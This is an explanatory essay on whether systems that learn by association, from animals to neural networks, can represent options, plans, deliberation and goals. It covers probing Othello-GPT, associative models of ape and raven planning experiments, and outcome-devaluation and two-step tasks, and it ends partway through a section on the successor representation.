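# Can Systems That Learn by Association Represent Options, Plans, Deliberation and Other Agents' Goals?

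## Association, reward and what it means to represent something

In associative learning, experience changes how strongly one thing leads to another. A dog that hears a bell before every meal starts to salivate at the bell. A cat that has got out of a box by lifting a lever lifts it sooner next time. Each animal has acquired an association, which is a learned link by which one state, stimulus or response makes another more likely. Psychologists have studied such links for more than a century, and some of the methods that train today's neural networks descend from that work. The question is how much this kind of learning can achieve, because an association seems to record only that something worked, or that one thing followed another, and much intelligent behaviour looks as if it needs more.

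One example can illustrate all four capacities. Someone baking for a friend who arrives in an hour finds that there are no eggs. She could go to the shop, ask a neighbour or bake something else. Each of these is an option, a course of action that she represents before taking it. To use the shop, she would turn the oven on, walk there and back, and mix the batter while the oven finishes heating. A sequence like this is a plan if she judges it by where it leads and then follows it. As she works through it, she remembers that the shop shuts at six and decides to ask the neighbour instead. This is deliberation, because it involves intermediate steps that can change her choice. When the neighbour opens the door holding an empty sugar bowl, she sees that he wants sugar and offers a swap. She is attributing a goal to him, which means representing what he is trying to bring about and using that to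 predict or influence what he does.

A sceptic can describe the whole evening without any of this. After enough evenings with no eggs, seeing the empty carton might simply trigger the walk next door.

### From the law of effect to prediction error

The sceptic's version goes back to Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who shut cats in "puzzle boxes" and timed their escapes. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, summed up the results in the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to a situation, the ones closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation" and so more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. He expected the habit to form quickly if the door opened one second after the cat turned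 a button, but almost certainly never to form if the door opened after five hundred seconds.

On this account, the cat learns a stimulus-response association between the box and the movement, which includes nothing about food or doors. The reward strengthens the association but, as Delamater (2011) points out in *At the Interface of Learning and Cognition*, is not part of what the animal stores.

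Thorndike thought this was enough to explain even reasoning: "the laws of exercise and effect account for all learning". (The law of exercise adds that repetition strengthens a connection.) He explained a man uncovering his head in church as two habits in sequence. The sight of bare heads prompts the thought "hat off", and the thought prompts the movement.

Later experiments showed that pairing alone does not explain even simple learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes the standard case, Leon Kamin's blocking experiments of 1969. A rat first learns that a light predicts a shock. Then a sound accompanies the light, and the shock follows both every time. The rat does not learn that the sound predicts the shock, because the light already predicts it.

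Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that explains this. In the notation of *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing*, the change in a cue's associative strength on one trial is

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha\beta\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j x_j\Big)\,x_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the strength of the link from cue $i$ to the outcome, and $x_i$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if absent. The outcome sets a ceiling on learning, $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates between 0 and 1 for the cue and the outcome, respectively. The bracket is the prediction error, which is what happened minus what all the cues present jointly predicted. If $\alpha\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the light's strength rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and levels off near 1. When the sound joins in, the light already predicts the whole shock, so the bracket is about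 zero and the sound's strength stays close to where it started.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as one lump, with no time inside it. Temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning (the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward), applies the same idea moment by moment:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

$V(s)$ estimates how much reward will follow from situation $s$, $r$ is the reward that arrives now, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ discounts future reward. The next situation's estimate stands in for rewards that have not come yet. A chess position one move from a win acquires a high value, then the position before it does, and so on back to positions reached long before any reward. This solves much of the problem of delayed reward, which would have kept Thorndike's cats from learning.

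The result is a stored value, a number learned from past reward that records how good a situation or action has been, but not why. Model-free learning acquires such values, or action tendencies, directly from reward, without a separate model of what actions lead to. Model-based choice predicts the outcome of each action and judges those outcomes. For example, a model-free rat at a fork with a value of 0.8 for left and 0.3 for right goes left. A model-based rat predicts that left leads to food and right leads to water, so its choice depends on whether it is thirsty. Edward Tolman argued in the 1940s that rats have something like this kind of model. Model-free choice takes little computation but needs a lot of experience. One well-known system needed 50 million frames, about 38 days of play, for each Atari game it learned, though later systems learned many of those games from less than two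 hours of play.

### Neural networks and the associative tradition

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes on a result. The network's activations are the numbers its units compute while processing one input.

Training changes the weights. For a language model, the first stage is next-token prediction (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model receives "the kettle is on the" and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text. An algorithm works out a small change to each weight that would have made that token more probable, makes the changes, and moves on to the next piece of text. Training by reward uses a grade instead of a right answer, such as a game score for a move or a rater's score for a reply. The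 update makes well-graded outputs more probable, which is close to the law of effect.

The rules used to train neural networks closely resemble models of associative learning. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* describes the delta rule, the usual training rule for such networks, as very closely related to the Rescorla–Wagner rule. *Synchrony can destabilize reward-sensitive networks* presents the Rescorla–Wagner rule as gradient descent, a series of small weight changes that shrink the average squared gap between the reward and the prediction. Large networks also learn by gradient descent. It is fair to call their training associative in the sense that they change in response to the gap between their output and what came next, or to the reward that followed, and nobody writes in rules about the subject matter.

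A two-layer network can learn only direct links from cues to outcomes, whereas a deep network has many layers in between, and the training rule does not specify what those layers come to compute.

### The rule and what it produces

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four claims that are often all called associationism. The first is that minds learn by picking up which things go together. The others are about what a mind stores, how one thought leads to the next, and what mechanism carries out these processes. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the rest, and most of the confusion in this area comes from mixing up the claim about learning with the claim about storage.

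Suppose a father makes dinner every time he comes home. His child might acquire a bare link, so that the thought of daddy being home brings up the thought of dinner. This is an associative structure, in which one state directly activates another. From the same experience, the child might instead acquire the conditional *if daddy is home then dinner will come soon*. Unlike a bare link, a conditional can combine with other things the child knows. Reasons also don't change associative links. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk will feel queasy at the smell of it, even after learning that poison in the sauce caused the sickness. Only further experience of the right kind weakens the link.

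The encyclopedia finds no reason in principle why associative learning could not produce either result. It makes the same point about a network that learns to predict the next frames of an Atari game and then practises using its own predictions. The network learns from associations between actions, observations and rewards, but calling the resulting model of the game a set of unstructured pairings might well be misleading.

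Knowing that a system learned only by association does not tell us whether it contains only associations. Delamater argues that a purely associative system may still produce behaviour that looks like rational inference, and that parsimony favours the associative account where it is adequate. That seems right as a default, but distinguishing association from inference then requires looking inside the system or designing a situation in which the two accounts predict different behaviour.

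### When a state counts as a representation

To look for a plan inside a system, we need some idea of what would count as finding one. Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation". In that sense, any system with internal activations trivially has representations.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels of representation, from loosest to strictest. At the first level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second level requires that the information be useful to the system or in a form it could use. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but in such a tangled form that the brain needs several more stages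 to extract it. The third level requires that the state affect what the system does. A rat could have a clear internal record of the texture of a maze's walls that never influences where it turns.

Harding's criteria are that the state carries the information, that the system uses it in performing its task, and that the state could in principle be wrong. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) keeps the first two in substance but replaces the third with a requirement that the state support robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives changes in circumstances. Yetman argues that error alone explains little, since a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right still works for a driver who stays on them. Robustness is probably the more useful criterion for questions about planning, because the rival explanation is nearly always a habit that works only under the training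 conditions.

Put together, these accounts suggest three things to ask of any supposed option, plan or goal inside a system:

1. Can an observer decode the information from the system's internal states?
2. If someone changes those states, does behaviour change in the way their supposed content predicts?
3. Does the information play the role of an option, plan or goal in new cases, where a memorised response would fail?

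Successful behaviour alone does not settle any of these questions. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children by a route she has never taken. If she turns up with the children, she may have used a map, or she may have a habit of turning right when lost, in a town where that happens to work.

### A worked example: the board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a game on an eight-by-eight board in which placing a disc can flip a line of the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its predicted moves are almost always legal, which raises the question of whether it keeps track of the board.

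Researchers can address the first question with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a chosen fact, here the state of each square, from a network's activations. The original team trained linear probes to label each square "black, white or empty", and the probes did rather badly. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead used "mine, yours or empty", from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes succeeded. A re-test in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found an accuracy of 0.745 with the first set of labels and 0.986 with the second. The network had held the information in an easily readable form, so a probe's failure is poor evidence that information is missing.

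To address the second question, researchers intervene by changing the activations during processing and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations for a single square in the direction that their probe associated with "mine". This in effect flipped one disc inside the network while the list of moves stayed the same. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network uses the information the probe found, because the network responded to a position that its input did not describe.

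To see how the model handled new cases, the original team retrained it on games with a quarter of the game tree missing, then tested it on games drawn from the whole tree. Yetman reports that 99.98% of its moves were legal, which all but rules out a memorised table of games. The result is less direct evidence about the internal board, because the team scored the model's moves and not its internal states.

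### Why decoding alone proves little

A powerful enough probe can succeed by computing or memorising an answer that the network never computed, so researchers prefer small linear probes. They also run control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which give each word a random label. A probe that learns the random labels as well as the real ones is memorising words.

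A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with its target. Yetman recounts an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true from false statements using the activations of the language model LLaMA. Accuracy ranged from about 72% to 97%, but on negated versions of the same statements it fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, so the probes were not detecting truth. Othello-GPT shows a milder form of the problem, because much of the black-or-white answer can be predicted from where players put their discs, without working out any flips. The re-test measured how much probes improved on a baseline with only that knowledge. When the labels were black, white and empty, even a nonlinear probe with 0.89 accuracy closed only 45% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The linear probe closed 92% when the labels were mine, yours and empty.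 The case for an internal board is sound, but it rests on the results with mine, yours and empty.

A probe can also find information that is present in a network but that the network doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B into component features and removed some of them to see which ones affected its judgements of truth. Removing features that both the model and a truth probe relied on flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. Sampling noise may partly explain this. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces some of these failures to noise that gives even unused directions a slight correlation with the target, which an unconstrained probe can exploit.

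Interventions also have weaknesses. A network may compute the same thing in two places, so that disabling one changes nothing. A change in the output shows that a state matters, but not what it represents. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes and interventions gave conflicting results in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, the activations at the objects' positions contained the count, but replacing them had no effect. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions changed the answer, even though probes found little trace of the count there.

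A model can also use a representation at some points in a task and not at others. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game of Othello, when nearly every empty square is a legal move, Othello-GPT often determines its next move before it has finished computing the board state.

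## How stored values alone can look like planning

One common test of planning is whether an animal will take a tool it can't use yet and keep it for use later, in another place. Kabadayi (2017), in *Planning and inhibition in corvids*, traces this "spoon test" to the psychologist Endel Tulving, who took the idea from an Estonian children's story. In the story, a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the chocolate pudding because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. Several apes and ravens have passed the test. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated two of these experiments with a learner that stores only values, and the simulated animals also passed.

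### Two memories and a rule for choosing

In Lind's model, an animal faces a stimulus $S$, performs a behaviour $B$, and then faces a new stimulus $S'$. It learns two stored values from this. One, $v$, is the value of performing $B$ when facing $S$. The other, $w$, is the value of facing $S$ in the first place. After each step they change as follows:

$$\Delta v_{S\to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S\to B})$$

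$$\Delta w_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

Here $u_{S'}$ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, which is high for food and zero for a piece of plastic, and $w_{S'}$ is the value it has acquired through learning. As before, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the bracketed terms are prediction errors. The second equation is temporal-difference learning with no discount on future reward.

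The model then chooses among the available behaviours with probability

$$\Pr(S\to B)=\frac{e^{\beta v_{S\to B}}}{\sum_{B'} e^{\beta v_{S\to B'}}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0, it chooses at random. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably it chooses the behaviour with the highest $v$.

The term $w_{S'}$ lets the model learn a sequence. Psychologists call the effect conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. A rabbit that has often heard a click just before food will learn new behaviours that produce only the click. So a behaviour can gain value by leading to something that has previously led to food.

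### Three trials with a tube

Suppose that taking a tube leads an ape to an apparatus, where it uses the tube to get food worth 10. All values start at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

On the first trial, taking the tube leads to an apparatus that has no value yet, so the value of taking the tube stays at 0. Using the tube leads to food, so the value of using it rises halfway to 10, and so does the value of the apparatus. On the second trial, taking the tube leads to an apparatus now worth 5, so the value of taking it rises halfway to 5, reaching 2.5. The value of the apparatus rises to 7.5. On the third trial, the value of taking the tube rises halfway from 2.5 to 7.5, reaching 5.

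If the ape now has to choose between the tube and three distractors worth 0, with $\beta = 1$, the choice rule gives these probabilities:

| Trials completed | Value of using the tube | Value of taking the tube | Probability of choosing the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5 | 98% |

Value moves back one step per trial, so the first behaviour in a chain of ten would start to gain value only on the tenth trial.

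With the same numbers, the ape also appears to show self-control. When a snack worth 2 is added to the tray, the ape still chooses the tube about 93% of the time after three trials. Without $w$, taking the tube never gains value, because an apparatus has no inborn value. The ape then chooses the snack 65% of the time and the tube 9%.

Nothing in this system represents the later use of the tube. Taking the tube has a value of 5 because it led to the apparatus in the past and the apparatus led to food, but the system can't recover this history from the number. If someone smashed the apparatus in front of the ape, the value would still be 5, and it would fall only as the ape kept taking the tube and getting no food.

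### The apes

The first experiment Lind simulated comes from Mulcahy and Call's *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). Bonobos and orangutans in Leipzig first learned to get food by inserting a plastic tube into an apparatus, over at least 11 training trials. In the test, as described in Science News' *Mental Leap*, an ape entered the room and found the tube, a dowel, a plastic dish and a bowl, with the apparatus behind a Plexiglas panel. It could carry something away when it left. The researchers then cleared the room, removed the panel, and let the ape back in an hour later.

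Six apes had 16 trials each and succeeded on 7 of them on average, or 44%. The best ape succeeded 15 times and the worst twice. Lind takes 25% as the chance level because one object in four was useful. That figure is, if anything, too high, because an ape could also fail by leaving the tube in the waiting room.

The best orangutan and the best bonobo then did the test with a 14-hour overnight delay. They brought back the right tool about half the time, according to Science News. In a third experiment, the tool was a hook that the apes had used to pull in a bottle on at least five training trials. They did better than baseline even though they couldn't see the apparatus when they chose.

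Mulcahy and Call knew that the apes might just have learned that carrying the tool comes before getting food, so they ran a fourth experiment with new apes. An ape that brought the hook back got a reward without having to use the hook. If carrying the hook were just a rewarded habit, the new apes should have learned it equally well. By Lind's count, they brought back the right tool only 2 times in 16, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes in the earlier experiments had planned.

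Daniel Povinelli, who studies ape cognition, was unconvinced. The apes had trained with the pipe and had no experience with the other objects, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare", he told Science News. Most of the apes also didn't bring the pipe back consistently until halfway through the test, as one would expect if they were learning an association during it.

### The ravens

Wild ravens neither use tools habitually nor barter, so they are a good species for testing whether planning extends beyond an animal's natural specialities. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath tested five hand-raised ravens, with four in each of two conditions. In one, the birds learned over five trials to open a box with a stone. In the other, they learned over 35 trials to give a person a bottle cap as a token in exchange for food.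 They also handled the distractor objects and found them useless.

Before the first test, the ravens saw the baited box when they had no stone, or met a person who asked for a token when they had none. An hour later, in a different place, they chose from a tray that held the stone or token and three distractors. The box or person came back after 15 minutes or, in a later experiment, after 17 hours. Two further experiments added a small piece of food to the tray, so a raven had to pass up an immediate treat to get a better one with the stone or token.

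The ravens chose the useful object this often:

| Experiment, in the order run | Delay before use | Chance level | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 25% | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 3, with a small treat on the tray | 15 minutes | 20% | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 2 | 17 hours | 25% | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 4, with a small treat on the tray | none | 20% | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

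In the first experiment, they exchanged only about 78% of the tokens they had chosen. When the tray held the small treat but no stone or token, they took the treat every time, so they did want it.

### How closely the simulation matches

Lind put 500 simulated animals through each study, keeping the study's order and approximate number of trials. Food was worth 6 and the small treat 2, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 1. Every object started with the same value, so any preference had to come from training.

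Both the simulated and the real apes chose the useful object more often than chance, improved over the first two experiments, and did worse in the third, when the tool changed. The simulated ravens outperformed the simulated apes from the first test, because they had experience with the distractors and, in the token condition, far more training. Their performance fell when the small treat appeared and was close to perfect in the final experiment. The simulations matched the real ravens closely with the token but less closely with the stone, where the real ravens did better. When Lind removed $w$ from the model, the simulated animals never learned to choose the tool and increasingly took the treat instead.

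The model fit the fourth ape experiment worst, with simulated apes fetching the hook more often than the real ones did. Lind notes that a larger penalty for carrying things would reduce the difference. That may be right, but Mulcahy and Call designed this experiment to tell planning from association, so adjusting the model afterwards to fit it isn't very convincing. However, the experiment is not a very clean control. It used new animals, two of the four never attempted the task, and the link between carrying a hook and finding food was harder to learn than the link between using a hook and getting food.

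The long delays barely affect the model, because neither $v$ nor $w$ fades while the simulated animal waits, facing a background stimulus for one time step per minute. As Lind describes the delayed trials, the raven can choose the object twice, first from the tray, which leads to nothing, and again after the wait, which leads to food. So the simulated raven takes the stone from the tray because taking it has been rewarded on other occasions. It never has to connect its choice at the tray with food 15 minutes later, although the test was supposed to require this.

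### What follows from the match

Lind concludes that we can't rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of both studies. This seems right, and it matters because both research teams had presented their findings as evidence of something more. It's also more careful than the announcement from Stockholm University, Lind's employer, which said the study "rejects" the idea that ravens and great apes have human-like planning capacities.

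The simulations don't show that the animals failed to plan, because an ape that pictured the apparatus and worked out what it would need would also take the tube. Lind compared the model with a simpler associative model but not with one that plans. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, describe that missing comparison for food-storing birds. In simulations by Johanni Brea and colleagues, one model replayed past experiences and another only linked cues of time and place to states such as hunger. Both matched the behaviour of real birds.

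A simulation also contains only the behaviours that its designer puts in. Lind's simulated apes could take the tube, use it, take a distractor or do nothing. One of the real orangutans brought back the wrong tool and then reshaped it until it worked. This is a single incident, and the orangutan had the apparatus in front of it when it reshaped the tool, so it provides little evidence about foresight. But reducing a task to a short list of actions leaves out behaviour like this, which is a common complaint about such models.

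Animals do sometimes choose by stored value. In *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, Seed, Clayton and colleagues describe starlings that learned to peck a blue key when hungry and a red key when partly fed. Blue produced food after 15 seconds and red after 10. The timing of the birds' pecks showed that they knew both delays accurately, but when they later had to choose, they preferred blue because of the value it had acquired when they were hungry.

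### The case for planning in ravens

Kabadayi and Osvath had already argued against habit as an explanation. One of their two main arguments was based on the birds' first trials. Across the two conditions, the ravens chose the right object in all eight first trials and used it in six. No bird could have formed a habit of choosing the stone from the tray before it had seen the tray. These results rule out learning during the test, but Lind's model doesn't depend on such learning. In the worked example, after three training trials, the ape had a 98% chance of choosing the tube the first time it had to choose.

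Their other argument was that if the stone were simply valuable in itself, the ravens should have preferred it to the small treat equally often however long they had to wait. They chose it about 74% of the time with a 15-minute delay and every time with none. Kabadayi adds that an object worth more than the treat should always be chosen. But in Lind's model a higher value only makes a choice more likely, and the values change during the experiment. Only every second choice of the stone could lead to food with a delay, while every choice could without one. The experiment without a delay also came last, after many more rewarded trials. This comparison therefore doesn't establish that the ravens took the delay into account, though they may well have.

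Monkeys are harder for the associative account to explain. According to Kabadayi, long-tailed macaques readily solve the tool problem when the tool and the food are both in view, but fail when time and distance separate them. Nearly all vertebrates have the kinds of learning that Lind's model combines, so it isn't obvious why a trained macaque wouldn't save the tool too. Lind would look for the explanation in how species differ in curiosity, attention, motivation and the behaviors they tend to show. That's possible, but Lind's paper doesn't simulate monkeys. The results for apes are also inconsistent. Bourjade, Call and colleagues found in *Bonobos and orangutans, but not chimpanzees, flexibly plan for the future* that chimpanzees failed a token test, while an earlier study had found that they could pass one.

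Part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) answered earlier critics by defining flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind points out that the model meets this definition, even though it can't simulate outcomes or imagine another time. This mostly shows that the definition is too loose, since it describes what an animal achieves but not how. The model has no plan in the stricter sense, because it never represents its future actions.

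Neither side has changed its position much. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, denied that the raven study demonstrates planning at all. Osvath and Kabadayi (2019), in *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time*, complained that other theorists had described the study's results incorrectly.

### Tests with more than one useful tool

The spoon test's basic weakness is that only one object on the tray has ever been useful. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment with children that shows how much this matters. The children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they valued highly, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they clearly remembered the problem.

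Researchers from both sides of the dispute worked together on the crow experiment and registered the design in advance. Crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a dispenser. They then learned the sequence of a trial using only the tube. A crow saw the baited apparatus for a minute, waited five minutes in the next compartment, chose one of five objects, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes later. In the test, the apparatus was sometimes the platform and sometimes the dispenser, so the right tool on some trials was a distractor on others. The other three objects were a ball, a small piece of apple and the stick, which had earned the most food in the preceding training.

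Four of the nine crows completed the training. Each of them then had ten test trials, in which choosing at random would give about 2 correct choices. One crow chose correctly 9 times, two 7 times and one 3 times. The first three did significantly better than chance, and would have done so even if they had learned to ignore the ball and the apple.

A learner with one fixed value per tool can't do this, because it would keep choosing the stick. So the result counts against Lind's model as it stands, at least for these three crows. Boeckle and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out association. The crows had learned to use stones on the platform, so seeing the platform might have made stones more attractive for the next five minutes. This association is more elaborate than what the simulated apes needed, but a crow could have it without representing the platform as something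 it was about to face.

Birds that store food raise another problem for the model. Scrub jays put more food in a room where they had gone without breakfast on earlier mornings, and some experiments suggest that jays can store food for a future hunger that differs from their present one. Lind accepts that the model, which does not include hunger, can't explain such results, and suspects that inborn specialisations are involved. The evidence is also mixed. The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports that Canada jays didn't show the breakfast effect and notes failed replications elsewhere in this literature.

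Boeckle and colleagues propose a fairly simple next experiment for the crows. After a crow has seen the apparatus, someone removes or destroys it while the crow watches, and then the crow chooses. If it wanted the stone for the platform, it should now take the apple.

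## Experiments that separate stored values from knowledge of outcomes

An experimenter could destroy the apparatus before the crow chooses a tool. Psychologists have used this kind of test for decades. After an animal learns to do something, the experimenter changes what the behaviour leads to or how much the animal wants that outcome, then observes the animal's next choice before it can relearn. A system with only stored values should carry on as before, while a system that predicts outcomes should change its behaviour at once.

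### Latent learning

An older experiment reverses the order. The animal learns about a place first and gets a reason to use that knowledge later. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onwards.

According to the law of effect, rats in the third group should still have been beginners on day 11, because no reward had strengthened any of their turns. Their errors should then have fallen gradually, as the first group's had. But if they had learned the layout while wandering, one meal should have been enough to make their errors drop sharply. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure of the data, shows such a drop on day 12. Hugh Blodgett had found much the same in 1929. *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision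 making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) describes how rats that had already explored Blodgett's maze went straight to the food on their first run after discovering it, while rats without that experience needed several trials.

It's hard to explain this with stored values. In Lind's model, value moves back one step per trial, so it would take about two weeks to reach the first of 14 junctions. Some model-free rules credit every action in a run as soon as the food arrives. They learn faster, but they would also strengthen the wrong turns that the rat took on day 11.

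So the rats had learned something without reward. They could still have learned it by association, since a rat could form links between each place and the next just by walking, and those links could hold the same information. Tolman's explanation was that the rats had formed a "cognitive map". Many psychologists take this as an early claim about inner representations, but Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that they are reading later psychology into Tolman's text.

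### Outcome devaluation

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats press a lever because of what it produces. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then put some rats off the earned food, and others off the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

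The lever must deliver no food during the test. If pressing still produced the spoiled food, the stored value of pressing would soon fall, and both kinds of learner would stop. Without food, a rat that has only a stored value for pressing cannot connect the illness with the lever, so it should press equally often whichever food made it ill. A rat that remembers which food the lever produced should press less if that food is the spoiled one, and Adams and Dickinson found that rats did press less in that case.

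A small example shows why. Suppose a rat has two levers, left for sugar pellets and right for grain pellets, and each pellet is worth 4. A learner that predicts outcomes works out the value of an action $a$ when it chooses:

$$Q(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability that the action produces outcome $o$, and $U(o)$ is what that outcome is worth now. When sugar makes the rat ill, $U(\text{sugar})$ falls to 0, and the value of the left lever falls with it. The other learner stores 4 for each lever and changes a number only after pressing that lever. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the choice rule from Lind's model ($\beta=1$), they choose as follows:

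| Situation | Value of left | Value of right | Probability of pressing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the illness, either learner | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| After the illness, predicting outcomes | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| After the illness, stored values | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Stored values, after one spoiled pellet from the left lever | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Stored values, after two | 1 | 4 | 5% |

In the real test neither lever delivers anything, so the last two rows never happen. Pressing lowers both stored values in the same way, and nothing in the test distinguishes the left lever from the right. Experimenters often use two levers to control for a general loss of motivation, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) note in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. A rat that just feels less hungry should press both levers less.

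The result depends on how much practice the rat has had. Adams found in 1982 that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. The usual interpretation is that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. This is harder to show in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, by Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018), reports five failed attempts to produce such habits in human volunteers.

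### Goal-directed action built from links

De Wit and Dickinson argue in *Associative Theories of Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2009) that rats' behaviour can be associative after 100 presses as well as after 500. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on knowledge of what the action produces and on a current desire for that outcome. A learned link can supply the knowledge, as long as the outcome is one end of the link.

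Thorndike's cats had links from stimulus to response, which don't include the outcome. De Wit and Dickinson consider two other kinds. With an outcome-response link, the thought of food brings to mind the action that usually comes with it. This explains why a picture of a snack can prompt someone to reach for the snack, but it isn't much use for comparing alternatives. A response-outcome link runs from the action to its result, so the thought of pressing a lever brings sugar to mind.

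Their model uses this second link together with a system that responds to the current value of outcomes:

1. The sight of the lever weakly activates the idea of pressing it.
2. The idea of pressing activates the idea of sugar, through a link that earlier experience strengthened.
3. If the rat currently likes sugar, the idea of sugar activates a reward system, which boosts the weak tendency to press until the rat presses.
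4. If sugar has made the rat ill, there is no boost, and the tendency stays too weak.

The model uses only links and activation, yet it passes the devaluation test on the first trial. It also explains habits, because with enough practice the direct link from lever to pressing becomes strong enough to produce the action without a boost.

This argument seems right. It implies that the devaluation test can distinguish systems that store only values from systems that store something about outcomes, but can't show whether that knowledge is stored as associations or in some other way. "Associative" describes how a system learns or what connects its states, while "goal-directed" describes what its choices depend on, so a system can be both. The model is less helpful for longer sequences because it explains little about how an animal would compare two routes with several steps each.

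### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment gives one informative test per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that tests the same distinction on every trial. A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. On either screen, the participant chooses between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning them.

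The revealing trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose that both screens are currently worth 0.5, and that someone chooses A, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner that credits the first choice directly with the final reward raises the value of A from 0.5 to 0.75 and chooses A again. A model-based learner raises the value of the blue screen to 0.75 and works forward from there:

$$Q(A)=0.7(0.5)+0.3(0.75)=0.575$$
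$$Q(B)=0.3(0.5)+0.7(0.75)=0.675$$

A model-based learner switches to B, which is the better way to reach blue. So if people are purely model-free, a win should make them repeat their first choice whether the transition was common or rare. If they are purely model-based, a win should make them repeat it after a common transition and switch after a rare one.

Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat the first choice overall ($p<10^{-8}$), but the effect depended on the transition ($p<5\times10^{-5}$). When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. People varied a lot, with the reward effect clearly positive in 14 of the 17, the effect of the transition in 10, and both in 7.

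Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains during the task. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracks prediction errors, which were model-free according to the standard theory. They found that the signal reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, and that the model-based part was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. This counts against the idea that the brain has two separate learners, one for habits and one for plans.

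### Storing where things lead

Stored values and a full model are not the only possibilities. In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, which stores how often each situation tends to follow from the present one:

$$M(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

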